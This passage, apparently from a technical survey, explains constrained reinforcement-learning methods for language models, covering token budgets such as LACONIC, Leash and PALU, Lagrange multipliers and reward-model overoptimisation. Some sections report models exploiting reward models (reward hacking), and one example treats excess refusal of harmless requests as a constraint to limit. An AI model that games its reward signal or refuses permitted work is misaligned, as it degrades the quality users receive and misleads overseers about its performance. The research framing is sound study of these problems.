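where a bar marks a group average. In the all-correct group, a multiplier of 0.1 now gives the response with the violation an advantage of −0.26 when the reward's weight is 1. The formula resembles GDPO's, with learned multipliers in place of fixed weights. Girgis and colleagues also make the weights, including λ_R, add up to 1. Raising one multiplier therefore still lowers the other weights, but by a known amount that does not depend on the group.

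This does not solve the original constrained problem exactly, as the paper acknowledges. Like GDPO, Constrained GRPO penalises rare violations more heavily, but its learned multiplier can correct for this. If the penalty is too strong, the violation rate falls below the threshold, which lowers the multiplier.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which trains agents under spending limits, instead omits the division by the standard deviation because dividing changes the gradient of the Lagrangian. A violation then carries the same penalty in every group. Training may be less stable without the division, as Liu and colleagues suspected in their tool-calling experiment with fixed weights.

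### Gridworld and maths results

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders of operation in a simple simulated game. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal across a ten-by-ten grid. It violates one constraint when it steps on lava, which covers a fifth of the grid, and another when its battery falls below 10 per cent. They set a limit of 1 per cent on each violation rate.

When GRPO combined the reward and costs before normalising, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there. The learned multipliers were small, but the effective weights were much larger and fluctuated. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose towards their limits as the multipliers adjusted, and results varied less across five runs. In another test with a battery limit of 10 per cent, the agent trained on combined scores often failed to reach the goal.

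The all-correct group in the table suggests why. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, so when every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, lava and battery violations alone determine the advantages. Here the agent reached the goal less often in exchange for safety that the designer had not asked for, although staying far below a limit does not breach it and a cautious designer might welcome the extra margin.

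The distortion can also weaken a constraint. In a driving simulation, cars stayed within the drivable area in 92.8 per cent of real test scenes with separate normalisation and 88.7 per cent with combined scores, even though training on combined scores had raised that constraint's multiplier almost to its maximum.

The language-model experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The objective was to write short responses, and the constraints required correct answers, the right format and a valid whole number as the answer. The format and whole-number constraints each had a threshold of 99 per cent. The threshold for correctness was 75 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 90 per cent for the 3-billion and 95 per cent for the 7-billion. Correctness therefore ranked above brevity only until the policy reached the correctness threshold.

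The table gives results on the test problems. PPO-Lagrangian uses the same constraints with Proximal Policy Optimization.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B | Tokens, 1.5B | Tokens, 3B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 347 | 753 | 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 297 | 330 | 127 |
| Constrained, combined first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 247 | 335 | 120 |
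| Constrained, normalised separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 293 | 350 | 257 |

Separate normalisation gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size, by 5.1 to 15.6 percentage points. The difference was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, where combining first halved the length of the responses and made them much less accurate. GDPO similarly shortened responses and reduced accuracy, but it uses fixed weights, so a lower weight on length might have narrowed its gap. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate on the largest model but much less accurate on the other two.

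None of the constrained policies met its correctness threshold on the test problems. With separate normalisation, the smallest, middle and largest models fell short by 3.8, 9.8 and 6.3 points. Girgis and colleagues report that the policies met every threshold on the training problems and describe the shift on the test problems as small. That description does not fit the 7-billion-parameter model trained on combined scores, which fell 21.9 points short.

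## Limiting response length with a token budget

A token budget limits how long a model's responses may be. Designers want one partly because an answer with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long to write. Zhu and Li count slow replies to simple questions among the obstacles to using reasoning models in products. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, measured an average of 5,560 tokens per response for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on 500 competition problems, many of which ordinary models can solve in fewer than 1,000 tokens. Some of this length is unnecessary. When Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, sampled many answers to the same questions, the longest correct ones were two to three times as long as the shortest.

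Many reward models give higher scores to longer answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that scores rose strongly with length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) reports that most of the increase in reward during training came from longer responses, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement.

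The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between score and length of 0.37 and 0.27 for two models with 8 billion parameters, where 0 means no relationship. A correction tested in the paper raised the first figure to 0.44. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so zero may be the wrong target. A token budget could limit length without changing the reward model, but the experiments below do not test this because they all use answers checked by a program.

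### L1 and ThinkPrune

Two methods from 2025 often serve as comparisons for newer work. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, state a target length in the prompt and reward the model for matching it. With n for the target and ℓ for the actual length, the reward for their first version, L1-Exact, is

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,|n-\ell|.$$

A correct answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7. If it misses by more than 3,333 tokens, it scores below zero, which is lower than a wrong answer of the right length. Training used targets from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so this happens only in extreme cases, such as a correct 500-token answer when the target is 4,000.

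L1-Max treats the target length as an upper limit. A correct answer of exactly that length earns 0.5, shorter correct answers earn up to 1, and longer ones earn less, down to 0. Wrong answers always earn 0, so this is a gated length reward. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model for about 300 steps with L1-Exact and 100 with L1-Max.

ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens and gives a reward of 1 only if a correct answer appears before the cut. Hou and colleagues lower this limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. In the last stage, a correct answer that needs 2,100 tokens therefore gets no more reward than a wrong one. On four maths tests, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's response length fell from 10,355 to 3,574 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 56.8 to 57.4 per cent. For QwQ-32B, a larger model that had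 already been through reinforcement learning, length fell from 8,763 to 4,494 tokens and accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

### Why a plain price per token leads to extreme brevity

L1 and ThinkPrune both fix the reward for length in advance. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, published in February 2026, instead set a limit on average length and let a multiplier find the price. The textbook version of this idea would train the policy on

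$$r-\lambda\,\frac{\ell-B}{B},$$

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, B is the budget and λ is the multiplier. The trouble is that the second term turns into a bonus once a response is shorter than the budget, and the bonus grows with every token removed.

GRPO makes this worse. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, four correct answers of 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 tokens are all within the limit, but their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The size of the multiplier cancels out, as it does with a fixed weight on length, and four wrong answers of the same lengths would get the same advantages. In groups where the answers are all correct or all wrong, the pressure to shorten stops only when the multiplier reaches exactly zero.

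Liu, Zhao and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with a budget of 550 tokens. Its responses shrank to fewer than 10 tokens, and accuracy during training fell from 40 to 8 per cent. The model later recovered, and its final test accuracy was 37.18 per cent, compared with 37.24 per cent using LACONIC's own cost. The main danger is therefore instability, since a developer who stopped the run during the collapse would have a useless model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes similar collapses with other length penalties under GRPO, often early in training.

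### How LACONIC works

LACONIC removes the bonus for responses that are already within budget. One training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a program marks each one correct (1) or wrong (0).
2. Each response gets a cost, which is zero up to the budget and then rises in proportion to the excess:

$$c=\max\left(\frac{\ell-B}{B},\,0\right).$$

3. GRPO computes advantages from the scores r − λc and updates the policy.
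4. The multiplier moves according to the average length L̄ of the batch, with step size η, and stays between zero and a ceiling Λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\left(\lambda+\eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\right),\,0,\,\Lambda\right).$$

The table shows the scores of four invented responses at three values of the multiplier, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000.

| Answer | Tokens | Cost | Score at 0.2 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.2 |
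|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |

These responses average exactly 2,000 tokens, so the multiplier would not change, although two of them exceed the budget. Step 4 uses the plain average so that short answers to easy problems can offset long answers to hard ones. If the average were 3,000 tokens, a step size of 0.002 would raise the multiplier by 0.001. When the multiplier is zero, the step is ordinary GRPO.

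### The ceiling on the multiplier

In the last column, the correct 4,000-token answer scores −0.2, below the short wrong answer. The ceiling prevents this reversal. A wrong answer scores at most 0, so a correct answer of length ℓ stays ahead as long as

$$1-\lambda\,\frac{\ell-B}{B}>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda<\frac{B}{\ell-B}.$$

This limit is lowest for the longest possible response, which gives the ceiling

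$$\Lambda=\frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}.$$

Here the formula's ceiling on the multiplier is 2,000/(4,000 − 2,000) = 1. At that value, a correct answer of maximum length ties with a short wrong one, as the table shows, so the multiplier must stay below 1 to keep the order strict. In their run with a 1,500-token budget, Liu, Zhao and colleagues capped the multiplier at 0.3, half of what the formula allows.

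The ceiling depends on the reward gap of 1 between correct and wrong answers. If a reward model scored two answers only 0.1 apart, the safe ceiling would be a tenth as high. The ceiling also only keeps correct answers ranked above wrong ones, so training can still make a long correct answer less likely when the other answers in its group are correct and shorter.

### What the guarantee is worth

Because LACONIC changes the cost in the policy update, it no longer solves the original constrained problem exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy this can lose. Let R be a policy's accuracy and C its average cost, with π* for the most accurate policy within the budget and π′ for the policy on which training settles. Since π′ maximises R − λC, π* cannot score higher on that sum. Rearranging, and using the fact that C is never negative, gives

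$$R(\pi^*)-R(\pi')\le\lambda\,C(\pi^*).$$

The worst case is the product of the largest possible values of the two factors. The multiplier is at most B/(L_max − B). The average cost of a policy within the budget is at most (L_max − B)/L_max, and it is highest when some responses have the maximum length and the rest have almost no tokens. The product is B/L_max.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the theorem limits the loss in accuracy to 0.5. If the best policy within the budget were right 80 per cent of the time, the trained policy would be guaranteed to be right only 30 per cent of the time. A maximum of 32,000 tokens would shrink the bound to 0.06, but it would also lower the ceiling on the penalty weight to 0.07, which might be too low to bring the average length within budget. The proof assumes that some weight up to the ceiling is enough to meet the budget, and that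 every policy update finds the exact optimum.

The inequality can give a tighter bound without the worst-case assumption. If the multiplier settled at 0.02 and the best policy had an average cost of 0.2, training would lose at most 0.4 percentage points. But nobody knows the best policy's cost in advance, so the evidence for LACONIC has to come from its experiments.

### Results on four maths tests

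The main experiment trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens. This model is DeepSeek-R1-1.5B after further reinforcement learning. Responses were cut off at 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing. The comparison includes Efficient-Reasoning, which uses a fixed length penalty. Results are averaged over four sets of maths problems, including the 2024 AIME.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
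|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.06% | 5,176 | 38.75% | 8,140 |
| GRPO | 48.40% | 3,484 | 29.58% | 6,122 |
| L1-Exact | 44.56% | 3,904 | 22.02% | 4,138 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 | 25.12% | 2,979 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.19% | 3,277 | 32.71% | 6,440 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 | 35.00% | 4,598 |
| LACONIC | 50.28% | 2,462 | 34.79% | 3,976 |

LACONIC cut average response length by 52 per cent and reduced average accuracy by only 0.78 points. The changes in accuracy were larger on some benchmarks: it fell by 4.0 points on AIME and 3.0 on OlympiadBench, and rose by 4.1 on Minerva, a set of science and maths questions.

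The GRPO row shows that the budget was not the only cause of shorter responses. GRPO had no length penalty, but answers that ran past 4,000 tokens in training were cut off and usually received no reward, much as in ThinkPrune. LACONIC gave shorter responses than GRPO and was 1.9 points more accurate. It was only 0.6 points more accurate than ThinkPrune, and used 13 per cent fewer tokens. The L1 rows are harder to interpret because L1's response length depends on the target in the prompt, so each row shows only one of many possible trade-offs between length and accuracy.

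Other models lost more accuracy. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's accuracy fell from 46.71 to 44.63 per cent and its response length from 9,940 to 2,914 tokens, though GRPO lost about as much accuracy without a budget. On Qwen3-8B with a budget of 1,000 tokens, LACONIC reached 52.23 per cent with 1,096 tokens, while GRPO reached 55.00 per cent with 2,042. A designer who puts correctness first would prefer GRPO for Qwen3-8B.

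### Longer responses than the budget allows

The DeepScaleR model was trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens but averaged 2,462 on the tests. It averaged 3,976 on AIME and 1,556 on MATH, which is easier. The budget applies to the average over training prompts, and AIME problems are harder than most of those. The higher cap in testing also lets a few very long attempts raise the average.

Tighter budgets led to proportionally larger overshoots:

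| Budget | Average tokens | Tokens relative to budget | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 1.23 | 50.28% | 34.79% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 1.38 | 49.11% | 31.21% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 1.41 | 48.33% | 29.58% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 1.64 | 47.05% | 28.12% |

Halving the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens reduced test length by only a third. Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe the budget as the only setting that needs tuning. That description fits training, where average length stayed near each budget, but a designer with a fixed limit on running costs would have to measure length on real prompts. Accuracy also fell mainly on hard problems, by 6.7 points on AIME compared with 1.9 on MATH.

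ThinkPrune also overshoots its token limit. After training with a final limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME. Hou and colleagues regard this as a strength because the model can still reason at length when a problem needs it.

The team also tested whether the multiplier needs to change during training. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a fixed multiplier of 0.05 gave 41.53 per cent accuracy and 1,528 tokens, while the learned one gave 47.05 per cent and 1,643 tokens. Compared with GRPO, a fixed multiplier of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and shortened responses by only 88 tokens. Part of the difference between fixed and learned multipliers may come from groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. In these groups the penalty disappears only when the multiplier is exactly zero, which never happens with a fixed one.

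### Leash, another limit on average length

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, developed a very similar method. Leash also ignores length below the target in the policy update and moves the multiplier according to the plain average. The main difference is in the score. A correct answer starts at +1 and a wrong one at −1, and with T for the target length the score is

$$\mathrm{clip}\left(r-\lambda\max\left(0,\frac{\ell}{T}-1\right),\,-1,\,1\right).$$

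In Leash, wrong answers already have the lowest possible score, so length affects only the scores of correct ones. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.1, a correct 12,000-token answer scores 0.8. With a multiplier of 1, the highest Leash allows, the same answer scores −1 and ties with a wrong answer. A correct answer can never rank below a wrong one, so Leash needs no ceiling based on the maximum length. However, unlike LACONIC, it cannot discourage very long failed attempts when every answer in a group is wrong.

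The table gives averages over four maths competitions, with the untrained model first in each pair of rows or more.

| Model | Target | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 4,000 | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 12,000 | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 8,000 | 70.1% | 12,042 |

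The smaller model kept its accuracy with 63 per cent fewer tokens. The stronger model lost about 1 point of accuracy at the looser length target and 5.5 points at the tighter one, which means much of its long reasoning was useful. All three trained models exceeded their targets on the tests.

At the 12,000-token target, a learned multiplier beat a fixed one by 2.4 points on the smaller model and 1.1 points on the larger one. At 8,000 tokens, the two scored almost the same. In the run with the smaller model, the multiplier peaked at around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. By then, the average training response had fallen to about 2,000 tokens, half of what the constraint allowed.

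Li and colleagues attribute the savings to less redundant self-checking. On AIME problems, the average count of words such as "recheck" and "wait" fell from 9.38 to 3.69. But responses also shrank from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens, so the count fell roughly in proportion to length and does not show that training removed self-checking in particular.

### PALU reverses the roles

Performance-Aware Length Update (PALU), a method by Gao and colleagues, minimises response length subject to a minimum accuracy. For each question, it searches for the smallest token limit L at which the policy's success rate is at least C, which they set to 0.8.

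A multiplier on the accuracy floor would be slow to adjust, so PALU replaces it with a simple rule. It starts every question at the maximum of 16,000 tokens and, after each pass through the training data, sets

$$L\leftarrow\begin{cases}L-\alpha & \text{if the last success rate was at least } C\\ L_{\max} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The step α is the length of the longest correct answer minus a chosen quantile of the correct answers' lengths. The main experiment used the median. Widely spread lengths suggest that the policy can solve the question with far fewer tokens, so the limit drops faster.

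Suppose seven of eight answers to a question are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 3,500, 4,500, 6,000 and 9,000 tokens. The success rate is 87.5 per cent and α is 9,000 − 3,500 = 5,500, so the limit drops from 16,000 to 10,500. If the policy's answers stay the same, the limit drops to 5,000 on the next pass. This cuts off the correct answers of 6,000 and 9,000 tokens, so the success rate falls to 62.5 per cent and the limit returns to 16,000. In practice, the policy also learns to write shorter answers while the limit is low.

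PALU reduced DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's average response length from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens over five tests and raised accuracy from 48.6 to 56.2 per cent. In the same comparison, L1-Max reached 48.5 per cent using 3,215 tokens, and ThinkPrune with a 4,000-token limit reached 51.2 per cent using 4,877 tokens.

Much of PALU's gain in accuracy may come from reinforcement learning itself, because the comparison has no model trained with plain GRPO. DeepScaleR-1.5B is the same starting model after further reinforcement learning without a length budget, and in the LACONIC tests it was more accurate than that model and its responses were about half as long. The cap on response length during training probably matters too. The starting model's AIME accuracy rose from 28.5 to 40.0 per cent under PALU, which allowed up to 16,000 tokens, but fell from 30.0 to 24.2 per cent under LACONIC, which cut responses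 off at 4,000.

PALU depends on correct answers varying in length. If they all had the same length, lowering the limit by one token could cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but rarely saw such uniform lengths in practice.

### Which formulation puts accuracy first

A constraint outranks the objective until the policy meets it, so LACONIC and Leash formally put length first and PALU puts accuracy first. Three invented policies show the difference, if every question is equally hard:

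| Policy | Accuracy | Average tokens | Rank with a 2,000-token budget | Rank with an 80% accuracy floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 95% | 2,100 | 3 | 2 |
| T | 82% | 1,900 | 1 | 1 |
| U | 70% | 1,500 | 2 | 3 |

The budget ranks U above S because S is 100 tokens over the limit, even though U is 25 points less accurate. PALU's accuracy floor reverses that order. Both rules rank T above S, in the floor's case because it gives no credit for accuracy above 80 per cent.

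The ranking is different for single responses. LACONIC's ceiling keeps every correct answer above every wrong one, and Leash's clipping prevents a wrong answer from ranking above a correct one. PALU gives a correct answer no reward if it exceeds the current limit, so that answer ties with a wrong one. PALU protects accuracy by restoring the full 16,000-token limit whenever the policy solves a question too rarely. Hard questions therefore keep their long reasoning, while LACONIC and Leash apply the same penalty for extra tokens on every question.

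## Choosing thresholds

A limit of 1 per cent on format errors, as in the Constrained GRPO experiments, lets one response in a hundred break the format. Anyone can check this by counting, and it means the same for every model. A limit on the score from a learned reward model is much harder to interpret. The Safe RLHF team used safety labels to fix the zero of its cost model, but most reward models learn only from comparisons. Such a model predicts that response y beats response y′ to the same prompt with probability

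$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right).$$

The zero point of the reward scale can therefore differ between prompts. A score of 5 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another, so a limit on the average score combines scores that aren't comparable. The scale can also change between versions of a reward model. A gap of 1 between two scores means the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but a more confident model spreads the scores of the same responses further apart.

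*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) converts reward-model scores into probabilities, which are easier to interpret. The method subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the policy's response to the same prompt, then applies the logistic function to the difference. If the policy's response scores 5 and the reference scores 4.15, the result is 0.70, a prediction that people would prefer the policy's response 70 per cent of the time. The paper uses this probability as the reward, but a threshold could also be set on it. However, the probability matched the preferences of a separate judge model only until the policy began to exploit the reward model.

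### Where more reward begins to lower quality

Reward models only approximate human judgement, so pushing their scores too high can make responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect by using a fixed reward model in place of human raters and training a second, proxy model on its labels. When Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a judge preferred the result to the starting model less than 1 per cent of the time. Capping the reward reduced the problem.

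Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used this effect to set thresholds in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Each reward has a level, which they call its proxy point, beyond which increasing it lowers true quality. They constrain training so that each reward reaches its proxy point and stops there.

The experiment was small. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The intent score was 1 if a classifier put both lines in the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise. Instead of using human ratings, the researchers judged the output by the average of six other automatic measures, three of similarity to the human line and three of variety. They picked these measures because raising either reward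 too far lowered them, so the experiment can show how to handle overoptimisation but not how common it is.

To find the proxy points, they trained the model on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and measured quality during training. In both cases quality rose and then fell, and the peak gave the proxy point for that reward alone. They then pooled the measurements and fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards, leaving out regions with little data. Its highest point was at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the two separate peaks. This point is a prediction, since no run had reached it.

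The best level for a reward moves because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose true quality is a − a² + b − b² for two rewards a and b, so the best level for each is 0.5. If training on a alone raises b half as fast, quality along the way is 1.5a − 1.25a², which peaks at a = 0.6. Quality keeps rising past a = 0.5 because b is then only 0.25, and until a reaches 0.6 the gain from raising b outweighs the harm from raising a. If the same happens when training on b, setting each threshold at its separate peak puts both at 0.6 and gives a quality of 0.48, compared with 0.50 at the true optimum.

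### From proxy points to constraints

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five ways to use the two rewards:

| Method | Objective | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of the rewards | Maximum drift from the starting model |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the proxy points | None |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at or below its proxy point |
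| μ-PPO | Least drift from the starting model | Each reward at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Least drift from the starting model | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

The last two reverse the usual arrangement, which maximises the rewards while limiting drift from the starting model. They treat the rewards as constraints, so reaching each reward's proxy point takes priority over staying close to the starting model.

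ξ-PPO needs multipliers that can become negative, so that a reward turns into a penalty once it passes its proxy point. The team keeps each multiplier m_i between −1 and 1. With N rewards, A_i for the advantage on reward i and A₀ for the advantage on staying close to the starting model, the policy trains on

$$A=\left(N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\right)A_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_iA_i.$$

With two rewards and multipliers of 0.9 and 0.2, closeness has a weight of 0.9. If both multipliers reach 1, its weight is zero.

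Over five runs per method, ξ-PPO achieved the highest quality, with μ-PPO a close second. μ-PPO let the intent score rise past its proxy point because a minimum on that score doesn't limit how high it can go. All-PPO did less well, probably because its multipliers swung back and forth. For a fair comparison, the team gave the fixed-weight methods the best weights from ten trial runs, the same number used to search for proxy points. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO remained more stable than PPO, whose weights the team had tuned for the original duration.

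The team also raised and lowered ξ-PPO's thresholds by 10 per cent. Lower thresholds gave faster early progress, but quality levelled off sooner. With higher thresholds, training failed to keep the policy close to the starting model and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the combined surface worked better than those from the separate peaks.

These results rely on the automatic measure of quality, which only weakly predicts what a reader would think. In one sample, a speaker is upset that a university rejected them. The human reply expresses sympathy, while ξ-PPO's reply is "What did you do?"

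### What the search costs

The ten search runs took 8 to 10 hours each on one high-end graphics processor, so finding two thresholds took about ten times as much computation as the training run that used them. To reduce this, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched within a single run of about 20 hours, using the Nelder–Mead method. For two rewards, this method keeps three pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair, measures the resulting quality, and replaces the worst pair.

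Suppose the worst pair of thresholds, with the intent threshold listed first, is (0.40, 0.16), and the other two pairs are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.20). The midpoint of the better two is (0.45, 0.19). The method then tries (0.50, 0.22), which is as far from the midpoint as the worst pair but on the opposite side, and keeps it if quality improves enough.

The single run produced good final quality, but the search had to be limited so that it didn't waste time on impossible targets. Moskovitz and colleagues started it near the untrained model's scores and allowed each pair of targets at most an eighth of the training steps. One search stopped at a local peak, and another found the highest point on the surface. The team cautions that few pairs were achievable, so the starting pairs may already have included a good one. Every version of the method also needs some access to the true measure of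 quality, which usually means paying people to rate responses during training.

### The same method with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO with a learned reward model instead of METEOR and the intent score. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a substitute for human judgement and to label the data for three smaller proxy models. They located the proxy point in several PPO runs, chose the most cautious value, and trained Alpaca-7B to stay at that value.

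The proxy score stayed near the threshold, but quality as measured by the larger model kept changing. Training was also unstable, and response lengths varied unpredictably. Many policies can have the same average proxy score, so quality can change while the score stays constant. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to show where overoptimisation begins.

BSPO's designers trace the problem to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In one PPO run, the proxy agreed with the larger model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the responses contained only tokens that were reasonably likely in that data, and on 58.1 per cent when they contained unlikely ones. BSPO discourages unlikely tokens instead of limiting the score, and quality kept rising with all three proxy models. However, its designers had less reason to tune ξ-PPO, a competing method,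 well. They also changed how ξ-PPO bounds the multiplier, because their runs had few updates.

### The multiplier as a price

Once training has settled, the multiplier shows how much of the objective a limit costs. Let V(d) be the highest value of the objective J_R that any policy can reach when the average cost J_C must be at most d. If λ is the settled multiplier, the best policy also maximises the Lagrangian, so every policy π satisfies

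$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)\le V(d).$$

A policy that meets a tighter limit d′ has an average cost of at most d′. Its objective is therefore at most V(d) − λ(d − d′), which gives

$$V(d)-V(d')\ge\lambda\,(d-d').$$

Suppose the objective is accuracy, the limit on format errors is 5 per cent and the multiplier has settled at 0.8. Tightening the limit to 4 per cent lowers accuracy by at least 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. For a change this small, the true loss is usually close to this. Likewise, loosening the limit to 6 per cent raises accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

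The designer can now decide whether it is worth losing eight correct answers in a thousand to avoid ten format errors. If it is, the limit should be tighter. Each further tightening normally loses more correct answers than the last, so moving the limit from 5 to 1 per cent would lower accuracy by at least 3.2 percentage points and perhaps far more. It is safer to move in small steps and check the multiplier again after each one. This method trades one reward against another, so it suits limits that can be adjusted, but not cases where the constrained reward has strict priority.

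The multiplier in the training log may need converting to give the exchange rate between the objective and the constraint. In ξ-PPO's formula with one reward, a multiplier of 0.8 leaves a weight of 0.2 on the objective, so the exchange rate is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the algorithm normalises reward and cost separately, as Constrained GRPO does, the designer also has to multiply the ratio of the weights by the reward's standard deviation and divide it by the cost's. If the multiplier keeps swinging, its average over many updates is a better guide than its last value.

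### Thresholds out of reach and thresholds too loose

A constraint's multiplier is informative only when the limit is achievable and affects training. The next table shows three invented constraints at the end of a run that capped multipliers at 10.

| Constraint | Limit | Measured rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken format | 5% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Mixed languages | 2% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 1% | 3% | 10 |

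This policy may be unable to meet the limit on refusals. If the lowest rate it can reach is 3 per cent, the excess is always at least 0.02. With a step size of 2, every update then adds at least 0.04 to the multiplier, which reaches its ceiling of 10 within 250 updates. At that ceiling, training will trade as much as 10 points of accuracy for a one-point drop in the refusal rate. The policy loses accuracy and still breaks the limit. When Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds too high, their multipliers also rose and the objective lost its influence.

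A limit may still be achievable when its multiplier is at its ceiling. If the refusal rate is still falling, the policy may only need more training. If the rate has stopped falling, the designer can move the limit to the best rate reached so far plus a small slack, which the policy has already shown it can meet. Some limits can also be met separately but not together. In the dialogue experiment, the policy could not combine a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

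The limit on mixed languages has the opposite problem. The policy stays well below it even without a penalty, so the multiplier is zero and the constraint has no effect on the run. The designer could lower the limit to 0.4 per cent without reducing accuracy. A loose limit is still useful because the multiplier will rise if later training pushes the rate above 2 per cent.

### A target that follows accuracy

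A designer can tie the threshold to what the policy has already achieved instead of fixing it in advance. *AALC* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for response length, rewarding brevity only when accuracy on a separate set of validation questions is close to a moving target. PALU's floor, by contrast, stays at 80 per cent throughout training.

Let a be validation accuracy divided by the target, and ℓ the response length as a share of the maximum, capped at 1. The length reward is

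$$R_{\text{len}}=1-\min\left(a^{\beta},\,\ell\right).$$

The main experiments set β to 128, so the reward depends very sharply on accuracy. The table compares responses of 200 and 600 tokens when the maximum is 1,000:

| Accuracy relative to target | a^β | Reward, 200 tokens | Reward, 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 99% | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

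At 95 per cent of the target, the shorter response gains nothing. At 100 per cent, it gains 0.40.

The target starts at 100 per cent accuracy. After each update it moves a tenth of the way towards the best validation accuracy so far, so it cannot stay out of reach, and it never drops below that best. If accuracy levels off at 70 per cent, the target is 97 per cent after one update, and a reaches 0.99 after about 36 updates. If accuracy later slips to 68 per cent, a^β falls to about 0.02 and the pressure to be brief almost disappears until accuracy recovers.

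The total reward adds the length reward R_len, with a weight of one millionth, to a correctness reward worth at least 0.9, so no wrong answer can outrank a correct one. But R_len also applies to wrong answers, so when every answer in a group is wrong, training still favours the shorter ones.

The experiments include a model trained on correctness alone, which several of the earlier studies of length lacked:

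| Model and test | Before training | Correctness alone | AALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 93.2%, 439 tokens | 97.2%, 194 tokens | 97.6%, 97 tokens |
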